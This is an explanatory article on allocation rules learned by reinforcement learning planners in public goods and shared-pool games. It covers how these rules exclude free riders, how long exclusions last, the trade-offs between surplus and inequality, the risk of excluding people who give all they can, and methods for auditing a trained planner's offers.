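# Cooperation-enforcing rules learned by AI, and what it costs to be excluded by them

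## Shared resources, free riding and the ways a rule can punish it

A cooperation-enforcing rule decides what each member of a group receives from a shared resource, in a way that discourages members from taking without giving back. Neural networks can now learn such rules by trying out ways of sharing many thousands of times in simulation. Training strengthens whatever raises a chosen score, such as the group's total earnings. Many of the learned rules exclude members, for a few rounds or permanently, by giving them nothing usable from the resource or barring them from taking part. Exclusion can save a resource that free riders would have emptied, but it can also fall on people who were giving all they could and leave them with nothing to give back.

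The shared resource is often a common-pool resource, a stock that many people can draw on and that shrinks or collapses if they take too much or return too little. Examples include fisheries, groundwater and grazing land. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) attribute the problem to the difficulty of keeping anyone out and the fact that every unit one user takes leaves less for the rest.

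### The public goods game

The simplest laboratory model leaves out the stock altogether. In the linear public goods game each of n players receives an endowment eᵢ, puts some part of it, cᵢ, into a common fund and keeps the rest. The experimenter multiplies the fund by m and divides it equally, whoever gave what. A player's payoff for the round is

πᵢ = eᵢ − cᵢ + (m/n) · Σⱼ cⱼ

This is a dilemma when m lies between 1 and n (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026, *When Transparency Backfires*). Each contributed coin makes the group richer because m is above 1, but the giver gets back less than the coin because m is below n.

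One setting in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) gives four players 10 coins each and multiplies contributions by 1.6. Each contributed coin becomes 1.6 coins, which are split equally, so every player, including the giver, gets 0.4. Each player ends the round with 16 coins if all four give everything, and with 10 if nobody gives. A player who keeps all 10 while the other three give theirs ends with 22, and the others end with 12. A player who keeps more than sustained cooperation allows is defecting, and is called a defector or free rider. In the 2022 experiments, people's contributions under equal division fell over the rounds.

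To deter a player from withholding coins, a fine must exceed 0.6 per coin, because the player keeps 1 and loses only the 0.4 that contributing it would have returned. A player who keeps all ten coins ends with 22, and a fine of 6 only reduces that to 16, the same as cooperating.

In Baltaji and Varshney's version, an appointed leader imposes fines and nobody receives the money, so fines reduce the group's total. That total is the group's endowments, plus (m − 1) for each contributed coin, minus all fines, where m is the multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.6, each coin of fine cancels the group's gain from about 1.7 contributed coins. A fine therefore works best when players believe the threat and contribute, so that the leader never has to impose it.

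### A pool that four players must keep alive

Each round of the public goods game brings new coins, so a punished player can contribute again at once. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, removed that safety net. Their pool starts full, at R₀ = 200 units. In every round t a planner, meaning a central system that someone wrote by hand or trained, offers each of p = 4 players an amount eᵢ,ₜ. The player returns cᵢ,ₜ, anywhere from nothing to the whole offer, and keeps the surplus sᵢ,ₜ = eᵢ,ₜ − cᵢ,ₜ. What comes back grows by r = 0.4:

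Rₜ₊₁ = min(R₀, Rₜ − Σᵢ eᵢ,ₜ + (1 + r) · Σᵢ cᵢ,ₜ)

The pool can never exceed 200, and once it reaches zero it stays there. Players do not know how many rounds remain. They can return only whole units, so a player with an offer below 1 has to keep it and return 0. (The 0.4 here is a growth rate. In the public goods example 0.4 was one player's share of a multiplied coin, and the two have nothing to do with each other.)

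In this game, the planner sets how much each player can take from the pool, and can exclude someone simply by setting their quota to zero. Exclusion is much harder in a textbook commons such as a fishery, where people help themselves.

If the planner offers the whole pool every round, players must return 1/1.4 of what they receive, about 71.4%, to refill it to the same level. They can keep the other 28.6%, which the instructions in one of the experiments rounded up to 29%. With a full pool of 200 units, the group can keep about 57.1 units a round, or 14.3 of the 50 offered to each player, for as long as the game lasts. If the players empty the pool at once, they get 200 units, the same total they would get by keeping 28.6% for three and a half rounds.

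Two simple rules mark the ends of a scale. Under the equal rule everyone gets the same:

eᵢ,ₜ = Rₜ / p

Under the proportional rule offers follow the last contribution:

eᵢ,ₜ = Rₜ · cᵢ,ₜ₋₁ / Σⱼ cⱼ,ₜ₋₁

Both make equal offers in the first round. A mixture gives weight w to the equal formula and 1 − w to the proportional one. An interpolating rule increases w as the pool fills.

If one player keeps everything every round while the other three return the sustainable 71.4%, the planner's equal rule still offers all four the same amount, and the pool shrinks by a quarter each round, from 200 to 150, 112.5, 84.4 and so on. After forty rounds, the free rider has collected about 200 units and each of the others about 57. If all four had shown restraint, each would have collected 571. The free rider therefore also loses in a long game, but for the first 13 rounds has collected more than if everyone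 had shown restraint, and has more than the other three throughout.

The proportional rule does distinguish a player who returns nothing from the others, and it excludes that player permanently. A player who returns 0 has a numerator of 0, so the next offer is 0. The player then has nothing to return, so every later offer is also 0. Keeping everything for one round therefore brings 50 units, then nothing. The other three players lose nothing at first, because they returned 107.1 units, the pool regrows to 150, and each again receives 50.

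That last figure follows from the proportional rule, which gives each player exactly 1.4 times what that player returned as long as the pool is below its ceiling. The commons then works like four private accounts, each growing at 40%. Because players can return only whole units, the rule also traps those who are close to zero. A player who returns 1 unit receives at most 1.4 and can again return only 1, and a player who returns 2 receives at most 2.8 and can again return only 2. A half-and-half mixture makes it easier to recover. After the defection just described, it would offer the defector 18.75 units and each of the others 43.75.

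Researchers usually report two numbers for such games, total surplus and the Gini coefficient of the players' surpluses:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |sᵢ − sⱼ| / (2p · Σᵢ sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is what player i kept over the whole game. G is 0 when all players have the same amount and approaches 1 in a large group when one member has everything, but with four players it cannot exceed 0.75. G is a poor detector of exclusion because it cannot show that someone spent nearly the whole game outside. It is 0.29 in the equal-rule example, which has one free rider and a ruined pool, but 0.22 in the proportional example, where one player sits out 39 of 40 rounds. An auditor who looked only at inequality would prefer the proportional game despite the exclusion, and might be right to, since the group's total is 1,764 units there and 371 in the equal-rule game.

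Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, tested the same two rules in a simulated network of overlapping local pools, where agents whose resources fall below a minimum cannot contribute. Equal shares drove cooperation and resources to nearly zero. Proportional shares held cooperation at about 0.5, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. Both rules failed in much the same ways when Koster and colleagues tried them on people in the pool game.

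### From a fine to expulsion

Punishments differ in how much they take, and also in whether the person can still contribute afterwards. Roughly from mild to severe:

- A fine takes part of what a player already has. The player goes on taking part on the same terms.
- A smaller share reduces what the player gets when the proceeds are next divided. The planner that Koster and colleagues trained in 2022 paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their endowment. New coins arrived every round, so those players could recover immediately. In the pool game a small offer also limits what the player can return.
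- Timed removal takes a player out for a fixed period. In the game of Perolat and colleagues, agents gather apples and can hit one another with a beam that removes the target for 25 steps of a 1,000-step episode.
- A cut connection ends dealings with particular neighbours. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a planner that recommended making or breaking links between people, who could refuse. A cooperating neighbour was worth 0.1 a round, so a defector who lost the link lost that income and kept the rest.
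- Permanent expulsion ends participation. The proportional rule amounts to this for anyone who returns 0, although the word appears nowhere in its formula.

The order is loose, since a long removal can cost more than one lost link among many.

Unlike a fine, exclusion may benefit the people who remain. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* attributes exclusion's strength in evolutionary models to this benefit, since removing a defector leaves fewer people to share the gains without reducing contributions. The effect is stronger in the pool game because the pool's ceiling stays at 200 when a player leaves. With a full pool, three players can each keep 19 units per round indefinitely, compared with 14.3 for four players. The remaining players gain these extra units even if the excluded player did not deserve to be removed.

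### Planners that punish and peers that punish

Reinforcement learning, the usual method for finding such rules, is training by trial and error. The learning system, or agent, observes its environment and chooses an action; its policy is the mapping from observations to actions. The agent receives numerical rewards, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise their expected sum. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. A policy usually starts out random and needs far more practice than people have time for, which is why McKee and colleagues trained theirs on simulated players. The pool-game planner also practised on virtual players, which were neural networks trained to imitate people. Its action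 was to divide the pool, and its reward was the four players' combined surplus.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once, each from its own reward and each affecting what the others experience. There does not have to be a planner. The apple gatherers of Perolat and colleagues could use a beam to remove a rival for 25 steps. They got no reward for using it and lost harvesting time by aiming it, but they learned to use it because a rival who is away picks no apples. An agent rewarded for its own harvest gains as much from the absence of a careful harvester as from that of a greedy one, whereas a planner rewarded for the group's total gains from an exclusion only if the total rises.

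Peer punishment uses resources only when there are defectors to punish, whereas an institution needs them permanently. *Competitions between prosocial exclusions and punishments in finite populations* includes this difference in its model. An appointed enforcer, such as Baltaji and Varshney's leader, falls between the two. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* reports that in long-lived human commons, the users themselves or officials accountable to them impose sanctions. A trained planner is not accountable to users in this way unless someone designs it to be.

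### Never forgiving, or forgiving quickly

The harshest conditional strategy in game theory is grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the other side defects once, and never cooperates again. Koster and colleagues compare the proportional rule to grim trigger because a single return of 0 is final.

Exclusion works well as a threat. If the pool game has probability γ of continuing after each round, a player who complies can expect 14.3/(1 − γ) units in total, while one who keeps everything gets 50 and then nothing. Complying therefore yields more whenever γ is above 0.714. In one pool-game experiment, each round after the twenty-fifth had a 20% chance of being the last, so γ was 0.8 and complying was worth about 71 units.

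Exclusion does not have to be permanent to deter defection, provided that players expect the game to go on. If the planner afterwards restores the offer of 50 from a full pool, five rounds of exclusion are enough to make defection unprofitable when γ is 0.8, and three are enough when it is 0.95. This is a small example of a general result. The proof in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) uses a strategy that sustains cooperation by punishing a deviator for a finite but long enough period and then rewarding the players who carried out the punishment.

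Permanent exclusion adds a good deal of harm when players make mistakes. In the pool-game experiments, for example, if a player ran out of time once, whatever the slider showed was recorded as their choice. If a willing contributor accidentally returned 0 in one round out of a hundred, permanent exclusion after a single such return would give that player a 33% chance of being expelled over forty rounds. A group of four such players would have an 80% chance of losing at least one member. With three-round exclusions, each player would miss about 3% of their rounds because of these accidents.

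One response is to keep the permanent punishment but require better evidence. In *Test-then-Punish* (2026), players trigger it only when a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that everyone is cooperating. Fully cooperative players can still be wrongly punished, but the designer can cap the probability of this over the whole game. The cap doesn't reduce the harm to a player who is wrongly punished.

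The other response is to forgive. Much of the theory comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by defecting, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move, so a single mistake can leave two such players retaliating in turn. Generous tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates after a defection, which ends the retaliation. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates after any round in which both players made the same choice, even if both defected. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) let strategies that remember two rounds compete in simulated populations of 1,000. Wherever full cooperation gave the highest payoff, the populations converged on strategies that cooperate after cooperation and can recover from mistakes.

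People behave similarly. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2012) had subjects play a prisoner's dilemma in which chance sometimes changed their intended moves. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the successful strategies did not punish a first defection, and many tried to return to cooperation after punishing. In *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, van Klingeren and Buskens (2024) report a laboratory common-pool game in which sanctions that grew with a person's record of defection did better in the long term than strict ones.

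But too much forgiveness can undermine cooperation. In Nowak's simulations, cooperation usually broke down because reciprocating strategies had drifted towards cooperating whatever the other player did, and so no longer punished defectors.

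## Choosing what the rule maximises and whom it practises on

A planner learns during training how long to exclude a defector and when to forgive one. What it learns depends mainly on the score it is trained to maximise and on the simulated people it practises on.

### From recorded games to a tested rule

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure that the pool-game study later reused. Researchers collect games played by people, train virtual players to imitate those people, train a planner on the virtual players, and test the planner on new people. They then add the new games to the data and repeat the cycle.

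The first data collection for the pool game covered 537 games, according to the preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024). Some groups played under random mixtures of the equal and proportional rules, some under a rule that split the pool at random, and some under early prototypes of the planner. This variety affects punishment because virtual players can only imitate recorded reactions. Under the purely proportional rule, a player who returns 0 never re-enters, so those games don't show how people behave on re-entry. Games with random splits give some information about this, since a player can get very little in one round and a good offer in the next.

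In the pool game, each virtual player's network has a memory of earlier rounds. It receives the four current offers, the four previous returns and the size of the pool, and predicts what fraction of the offer a person would return. The researchers chose four versions of the network that produced a high surplus under hand-written rules and a low surplus under the random rule. That choice favours virtual players that respond to incentives, which could make punishment look more effective than it is. The results of later games with people were close to those of the simulations, so any bias was probably small.

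The planner then plays thousands of simulated games, and the training algorithm adjusts its network to raise the score. The network's inputs and memory limit the punishments it can learn. The 2022 planner received only the current round's endowments and contributions and had no memory, so its punishments could not last beyond that round. The pool-game planner had a memory of the whole game. A version without one did almost as well, presumably because its inputs still included the previous round's offers and returns. Neither planner can set a share to exactly zero, because the last step of the network turns its outputs into positive fractions that sum to 1. The pool-game planner can still effectively exclude a player, because anyone offered less than 1 unit cannot return anything.

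Testing a rule on new people can reveal that the virtual players were misleading, and it produces data that nobody could have collected before the rule existed. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of neural networks that design auctions, taxes and sharing rules, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) call this a paradox, because researchers need good models of people to train a good rule, but they need the rule to find out how people behave under it. They also warn that people who know their play will train a future rule may change how they play to influence it.

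One way to address the paradox is to repeat the cycle many times. In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) ran seven cycles with 1,656 people. They began with a random rule and trained each new planner to win votes against a copy of itself. They gave the last planner 10,000 training updates but the intermediate ones only 2,000, because a planner that moves far from the recorded games relies on virtual players in situations no person has faced. Over the seven cycles, the regions in which the rule punished or rewarded players became more pronounced, so the rule became harsher towards low contributors. Players still preferred it to a strong rival.

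### Votes and total surplus

The score in that study was votes, as it was in Democratic AI. In pilot games, people's votes had mostly followed their payouts relative to their endowments. Koster and colleagues therefore gave each virtual player the following chance of preferring rule A to rule B:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 · (q_A − q_B)))

Here q is the player's payout divided by their endowment, summed over ten rounds. One extra coin raises q by 0.5 for a player with an endowment of 2, and by 0.1 for a player with 10. A planner that maximises votes therefore gains more by paying a coin to a poor player.

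The formula also flattens out. If everyone contributes everything and all have equal endowments, q averages 16 over the ten rounds. A player who gets 3 less than under the rival rule has only a 1.5% chance of voting for the planner, so taking still more from that player loses the planner almost no votes. The only remaining restraint is indirect, because a badly treated player may contribute less, which leaves less for the others.

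The pool-game planner maximised total surplus instead. Every unit counts the same however much a player has already lost, so this score has no such flat region. But the score doesn't depend on who keeps the units. With a full pool, three players can keep as much between them as four, so the score is the same even if the fourth gets nothing.

The players' behaviour favoured inclusion in that game. In simulations, Koster and colleagues found that groups with many active players returned too little on average to sustain the pool, while a lone remaining player returned more than necessary. Growth beyond the pool's ceiling is lost, so readmitting players when the pool is full adds to the surplus by using resources that would otherwise be wasted. If lone players had returned exactly the sustainable amount, maximising the same score would have favoured readmission much less.

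### What people voted for in Democratic AI

The 2022 game gave one "head" player 10 coins a round and three "tail" players the same smaller or equal amount: 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. The planner divided the fund, which was 1.6 times the total contributed. Koster and colleagues compared its rule with three hand-written ones:

- The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally, whatever anyone gave.
- The libertarian rule pays each player 1.6 times their own contribution.
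- The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of their endowment that each player gave.

Suppose the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4, the head player gives 5 coins and the tail players give everything. The fund is then 27.2 coins. The strict egalitarian rule pays everyone 6.8. The libertarian rule pays the head player 8 and each tail player 6.4. The liberal egalitarian rule pays the head player 3.9 and each tail player 7.8.

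Each rule had a weakness when people played under it. Contributions declined under strict egalitarian sharing. They rose under the libertarian rule, but that rule preserved the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players quickly learned to contribute, but the head player did not, because the head player did better by keeping the coins. With endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2, a head player who contributes everything alongside three fully contributing tail players gets back 6.4 coins, but would have 10 after contributing nothing.

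In the main experiment, 2,508 people played ten rounds under the trained rule and ten under one of the three others, in varying order, and then voted. Votes could affect players' pay because a rule's share of a group's votes was its chance of running the final paid rounds. The trained rule won 66.2% of votes against strict egalitarian, 60.8% against libertarian and 54.5% against liberal egalitarian. Koster and colleagues also give the counts by endowment, from which these percentages follow. The last column is for a planner trained on simulated rational players.

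| Endowments | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian | Against the rational-player planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 57% | 62% | 44% | 55% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 70% | 67% | 52% | 51% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 63% | 58% | 58% | 67% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 69% | 58% | 51% | 64% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 71% | 60% | 65% | 48% |
| All | 66.2% | 60.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% |

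(The counts against liberal egalitarian add up to 1,768 votes, while the published total is 1,744. The larger number would make the overall share 53.8%, which changes little.)

The trained rule was close to the liberal egalitarian rule. It paid players according to the share of their endowment they contributed, so a player who gave 2 coins out of 2 ranked equally with one who gave 10 out of 10. It differed mainly in returning almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half of their endowment. Koster and colleagues conclude that people facing a social dilemma prefer rules that allow sanctions against free riders.

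The results support that conclusion best when players have equal endowments. When all four players had 10 coins, the trained rule took 65% of votes against liberal egalitarian. When the tail players had 2 coins each, it took 44%. Those tail players could give only 0, 1 or 2 coins, so a threshold could do little to distinguish between their contributions, and in simulations the liberal egalitarian rule was already the best available at that endowment. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that poor players want a harsh threshold.

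Human referees did worse than the planner. Koster and colleagues recruited 61 former players, trained them for about an hour on virtual players and paid them £2 for every vote they won. In new games with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, 62.4% of players preferred the trained rule to the referees. The referees' payouts followed contributions less closely. They were less willing to give a head player very little, and they rewarded tail players less for giving generously out of small endowments. The referees had only a few practice games, so the result is weak evidence about experienced administrators. But they had the advantage of remembering what each player had done in earlier rounds, which the planner could not do.

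### Practising on rational players

Virtual players that imitate people are expensive, because someone has to collect the games first. A cheaper choice is to practise on simulated players who simply pursue their own payoff. Koster and colleagues built such rational players and trained a second planner on them. Each rational player has a number g, called generosity, which sets the contribution c out of an endowment e:

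c = e / (1 + exp(−g))

After each round, g changes in the direction that would have raised the player's own return, where y is the payout and α a learning rate:

g ← g + α · ∂(y + e − c)/∂g

These players know the rule exactly, treat everyone else's contributions as fixed, and vote by the same formula as the human-like players. The two planners were therefore trained to maximise the same score and differed only in how their practice partners contributed.

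When endowments were unequal, the planner trained on rational players paid mainly the tail players, who cast three of the four votes, and neglected the head player. Favouring this majority failed with real people because the head player soon stopped contributing, which shrank the fund and hurt even the tail players. Of 736 people who tried both planners, 57.2% preferred the one trained on human-like players. With equal endowments, the two planners performed almost identically.

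A likely reason for the failure is that the rational players consider only small changes to their contribution. They give more as long as one more coin brings in slightly more than it costs, even if they would earn more by keeping the whole endowment. A person who compares contributing with keeping everything stops giving. If simulated people go on contributing after bad treatment, the rule loses little in training by treating them badly.

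A larger example is the AI Economist, a planner that sets taxes for simulated workers who gather materials, trade them and build houses. Its score is total income multiplied by equality. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that it learned marginal tax rates above 50% for all incomes and up to 80% for lower ones. They cite this as the kind of implausible result that follows when simulated agents do not behave like people. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that in a simple one-step economy with a known optimal tax, the learned schedule matched the optimum to within statistical noise. In the full economy, according to the survey, the ranking of tax schedules depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on people not reacting in ways the simulation leaves out. For example, a high tax could drive real workers to emigrate or hide income, but the simulated workers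 cannot do either.

Imitation also has weaknesses. Tacchetti and colleagues note that virtual players trained on past behaviour miss sudden shifts, as when everyone buys a telephone once enough others have one. Both kinds of model can perform badly outside the conditions they were trained on. If a planner learns to exclude players for much longer than in any recorded game, it is therefore relying on reactions that nobody has observed.

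Simulated agents can at least be trained under a wide range of rules before the planner settles on one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a two-stage training process in which the workers first face random taxes and the planner starts learning only afterwards. Random rules serve a similar purpose in the pool-game data.

### Adding a penalty on inequality

Since total surplus takes no account of who gets it, an obvious correction is to subtract something for inequality. Koster and colleagues tried this with the second pool-game planner, which they had trained on a larger set of 990 human games. In outline, the new score was

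total surplus − λ · G

where G is the Gini coefficient and λ is the weight of the penalty, with the two parts scaled to a similar size. As they raised λ, inequality fell and so did surplus. Each setting covered 512 simulated games. No people played under the penalised planners, so how much surplus a more equal rule would cost with real players is unknown.

The penalty is much larger for long exclusions than for short ones. Suppose the active players keep the pool exactly full. If one player is out from the first round and the other three share equally, G is 0.25. If that player misses only 5 of 40 rounds, G is about 0.03. A planner with a moderate λ would therefore avoid permanent expulsion but could still use short exclusions freely, whether or not the player deserved them. G is also low when the pool collapses early and nobody has much, so the surplus term has to prevent the planner from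 reaching equality that way.

Other work on unequal agents suggests that equality and output conflict partly because the planner lacks information about the agents. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, used a version of the AI Economist's economy with four workers whose building skills were hidden from the tax planner. Their planner estimated each worker's hidden traits from past behaviour and used the estimates to set taxes. It achieved similar productivity to a standard planner without these estimates, and considerably more equality. A third planner, which learned a model of the economy that left out the traits, increased equality only with a large loss of productivity.

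This evidence comes from simulated workers and from taxes, which never bar anyone from working, but it shows that a planner can sometimes reduce inequality by estimating workers' traits, without necessarily reducing output. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated traits can be hard to interpret, which would be a serious problem if a rule excluded someone because of one of them.

The rule also depends on how much weight the score gives to different people. *LLM Economist* (2025) used language models as a tax planner and as workers, whose skills were drawn from a distribution fitted to US census data. When welfare weights varied between workers, the planner moved towards flatter rates in the middle brackets and a lower top rate.

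### People the training data leaves out

Democratic AI's planner learned to judge contributions against endowments because unequal endowments were common in its training. Koster and colleagues report that only 966 of the 4,809 ten-round games used to build its virtual players had equal endowments. The planner also received each player's endowment as an input. In that game, the endowment was the most a player could contribute, so the ratio of contribution to endowment was a fair measure of effort.

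The pool game had no such differences, since everyone started with the same offer and could return all of it. Suppose such a planner later manages people with unequal needs, and one of them must spend 20 units a round on necessities. Out of an offer of 50, this person can return at most 30, or 60%. Another person has no such needs and returns 30 by choice. The planner's inputs are the offers, the returns and the size of the pool. These are the same in both cases, so it must treat both people the same way, although the first is returning all they can and the second is free riding.

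If capacity were added as an input, the virtual players would also need to differ in capacity. If they all had the same capacity, training could not teach the planner how to respond to any other value, and its treatment of a low-capacity person would depend on how the network happened to generalise.

The same happens when the data leaves a group out or includes very few of its members. Let q be the share of practice games that include a low-capacity player. The planner's average score is then

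(1 − q) · (score in ordinary games) + q · (score in games with a low-capacity player)

When q is 0, the second term vanishes, and harm to these players cannot affect training. A small q helps only a little. For example, if a harsher rule adds 10 units of surplus in each ordinary game but removes 100 in each game with a low-capacity player, training will favour the harsher rule until more than one in eleven games include such a player.

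Ordinary research practice can unintentionally exclude people. In the pool-game study, Koster and colleagues recruited only in the UK and the USA. Players had 90 seconds to respond, and anyone who ran out of time twice was replaced by a program that played at random. The researchers then discarded every game in which a player had dropped out, about 10% of the total. This is sensible data cleaning, but people with slow connections or frequent interruptions are likely to be missing from the virtual players as a result. Because the study collected no demographic data, nobody can check who else is missing.

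By design, both planners' networks treat the four player positions alike, so neither planner can learn to exclude someone because of their position. But they can still learn a rule that mainly excludes people who return less for reasons that aren't in the network's input.

Even a group that is well represented in training can be excluded if excluding it raises the planner's score. In the example above, if the other three players return the sustainable 71.4% of their offers and the low-capacity player returns 60%, a full pool refills only to 192 units. Without that player, it refills to 200. A planner trained to maximise total surplus therefore scores higher by excluding the low-capacity player, however many such players it has practised on, unless the others make up the difference.

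A rule trained to win votes would give the excluded person some weight, but only one vote in four. In Democratic AI's unequal games the poorer players were always the majority, so helping them usually won votes. A single low-capacity player in a group of four is outnumbered. Tacchetti and colleagues raise the same concern, that majority rule could override legitimate minority views, and suggest choosing participants more carefully and using more sophisticated voting rules. Koster and colleagues suggest adding protections for minorities to the score the rule maximises. Such protections would work only if the practice games included low-capacity players and the planner had some way of recognising them.

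## Reading a trained planner's rule: whom it excludes, for how long, and who returns

Researchers have to infer whom a trained planner will exclude, and when it will let them back, from the offers it makes. The planner is a neural network, so nobody can read its rule from the weights. Its training score isn't enough either, because very different patterns of exclusion can produce the same total surplus.

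### Four experiments with people

Koster and colleagues tested pool-game rules on people in four experiments. In the first, 160 groups of four played 40 rounds each, with 40 groups under each of four rules: equal, proportional, an even mixture of the two, and the trained planner's. Players' bonuses depended on their surplus up to a randomly chosen round, so they had no obvious moment to stop cooperating.

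| Rule | Pool lasted 40 rounds | Ended with all four players active | Gini coefficient of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 of 40 games | 2 of 40 games | about 0.1 |
| Half-and-half mixture | 12 of 40 | 12 of 40 | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 24 of 40 | 0 of 40 | just under 0.4 |
| Trained planner | 26 of 40 | 22 of 40 | just over 0.2 |

(The article gives percentages. It puts the planner's surviving games at 65%, and adds that "55% of these" kept all four players. Since 55% of 26 is not a whole number of games, the figure must refer to all 40.)

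The proportional rule kept the pool from running out almost as often as the planner did, but each of those games had lost at least one player by the end. The low Gini coefficients in the first two rows mostly reflect collapsed pools. The planner was far from reliable, since the pool ran out in 14 of its 40 games.

Koster and colleagues describe the planner's surplus as about 150% greater than that of the proportional rule, the best of the other three. But individual games varied a lot. The published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen planner game had a higher surplus than a randomly chosen proportional game about 71% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

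Among games that lasted to the end, a higher surplus went with more inequality under the proportional rule (a correlation of 0.69) and less inequality under the planner (−0.5). This is probably because a proportional game could do well with one careful player left in charge of the whole pool, while the planner's best games tended to keep everyone in.

The second experiment compared the same planner with the proportional rule and with a new hand-written one, the interpolating rule, again with 40 groups each. This time players read a short explanation of the rule before they began. The third experiment compared the second planner, trained on more human games, with the interpolating rule, with 80 groups each.

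The fourth experiment tested whether the planner's advantage came from players' inexperience or from the unusual bonus scheme. Eighty groups, half under the second planner and half under the proportional rule, played three games in a row. Players received their earnings from every round, and those under the proportional rule also got an explicit explanation of how much they could keep without shrinking the pool. The table converts the published statistics for all four experiments into the same kind of percentage as before.

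| Experiment | Comparison | Chance that a game under the first rule had the higher surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First planner and proportional | 71% |
| 2 | First planner and proportional | 69% |
| 2 | Interpolating and proportional | 66% |
| 3 | Second planner and interpolating | 61% |
| 4, first game | Second planner and proportional | 64% |
| 4, second game | Second planner and proportional | 82% |
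| 4, third game | Second planner and proportional | 89% |

The gap therefore widened as players gained experience. From the first game to the third, surplus rose under the second planner and fell under the proportional rule, even though players under the proportional rule had the clearer instructions. Nobody ran the same test with the interpolating rule, so it is unknown whether groups would also have improved under it.

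In simulations that could run to 1,000 rounds rather than 40, the pool lasted an average of 271 rounds under the first planner, 105 under the proportional rule and 32 under the equal rule. The standard deviation for the planner was 251 rounds, so the pool still collapsed early in some games.

### Plotting how long each exclusion lasts

To find out how the planner punished people, Koster and colleagues listed every exclusion and plotted its length against the round in which it began. They counted an exclusion as starting when a player whose last offer was at least 1 unit received an offer below 1, which is too little to return anything. Exclusions that last until the end of the game fall on a diagonal line, so a permanent exclusion that began in round 38 isn't mistaken for a short one.

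The planner often excluded people, but usually for only about one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. Koster and colleagues suggest the offer was meant to coax players back into contributing.

Some of these exclusions were too short to deter a player who cares only about units. Even if the game is certain to continue, such a player gains by keeping a whole offer of 50 unless they then miss at least three rounds. Exclusions of one or two rounds must have helped in some other way, perhaps by moving resources to people who were returning more, which let the pool recover.

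An auditor who copies this plot should supplement it, because the length of a typical exclusion doesn't show how much of the game a person missed. Eight exclusions of two rounds each add up to 16 missed rounds. The 1-unit threshold also counts people who are barely taking part as active, such as a player who gets 1.4 units each round and returns 1. Under the equal rule, an "exclusion" just means that the pool has run out for everybody, so the finding that the planner's exclusions were shorter isn't evidence about punishment.

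### Giving the planner a false pool size

Koster and colleagues also found that the planner's offers were more equal when the pool was fuller. On its own, this is weak evidence that the planner responds to the pool's size, because a low pool usually follows a round in which some players returned very little. The planner might have been responding only to those returns.

Koster and colleagues separated the two explanations by running games with virtual players in which they multiplied the pool size reported to the planner by factors from 0.1 to 6. When they cut the figure by 90%, the planner's offers became about as unequal as those of the proportional rule, and when they inflated it, the offers became more equal. So the planner responds to the size of the pool itself. Results for the largest factors are harder to interpret because a real pool never exceeds 200, so multiplying a pool of 100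 by 6 gives the network a number outside the range it was trained on.

Whether the planner excludes a player therefore depends partly on how the rest of the group has behaved. The same return may get a player excluded in a struggling group but not in a prosperous one.

### Regressing offers on earlier and later contributions

A third method is to find which of a player's contributions best predict the offer they get. Koster and colleagues regressed each offer on the same player's returns from four rounds earlier to four rounds later. For the proportional rule, only the return from the previous round mattered, as the formula requires, showing that the method can recover a known rule.

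The trained planner's offers were most strongly related to what the player returned in the same round, after seeing the offer. Koster and colleagues take this as a sign that the planner used generous offers to encourage returns rather than to reward past ones.

The same-round relationship between offers and returns would appear even if generosity had no effect on people's willingness to contribute, because nobody can return more than they receive. A player offered 50 will usually return more than a player offered 5. The regression does show that the planner wasn't simply basing its offers on players' last few returns. To test for coaxing, researchers would have to vary the re-entry offer at random and measure the fraction that players returned.

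### Writing a simple imitation

If a short formula behaves like the planner, people can examine the formula instead. Koster and colleagues wrote one based on what they had seen. The interpolating rule mixes equal and proportional shares, and the weight w on the equal part depends on the pool R:

w = (R / 200)²²

eᵢ = w · R / 4 + (1 − w) · R · cᵢ / Σⱼ cⱼ

Here cᵢ is what player i returned in the previous round. The researchers tried about a hundred exponents on virtual players and chose 22 because it gave the highest surplus. An exponent this high keeps the rule almost proportional until the pool is nearly full. With lower exponents, the rule began sharing equally while the pool was still small, and returning players got too little to take part properly.

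For a player who returned 0, the second term disappears and the offer is 50 · (R/200)²³:

| Pool | Weight on equal shares | Offer to a player who returned 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 |
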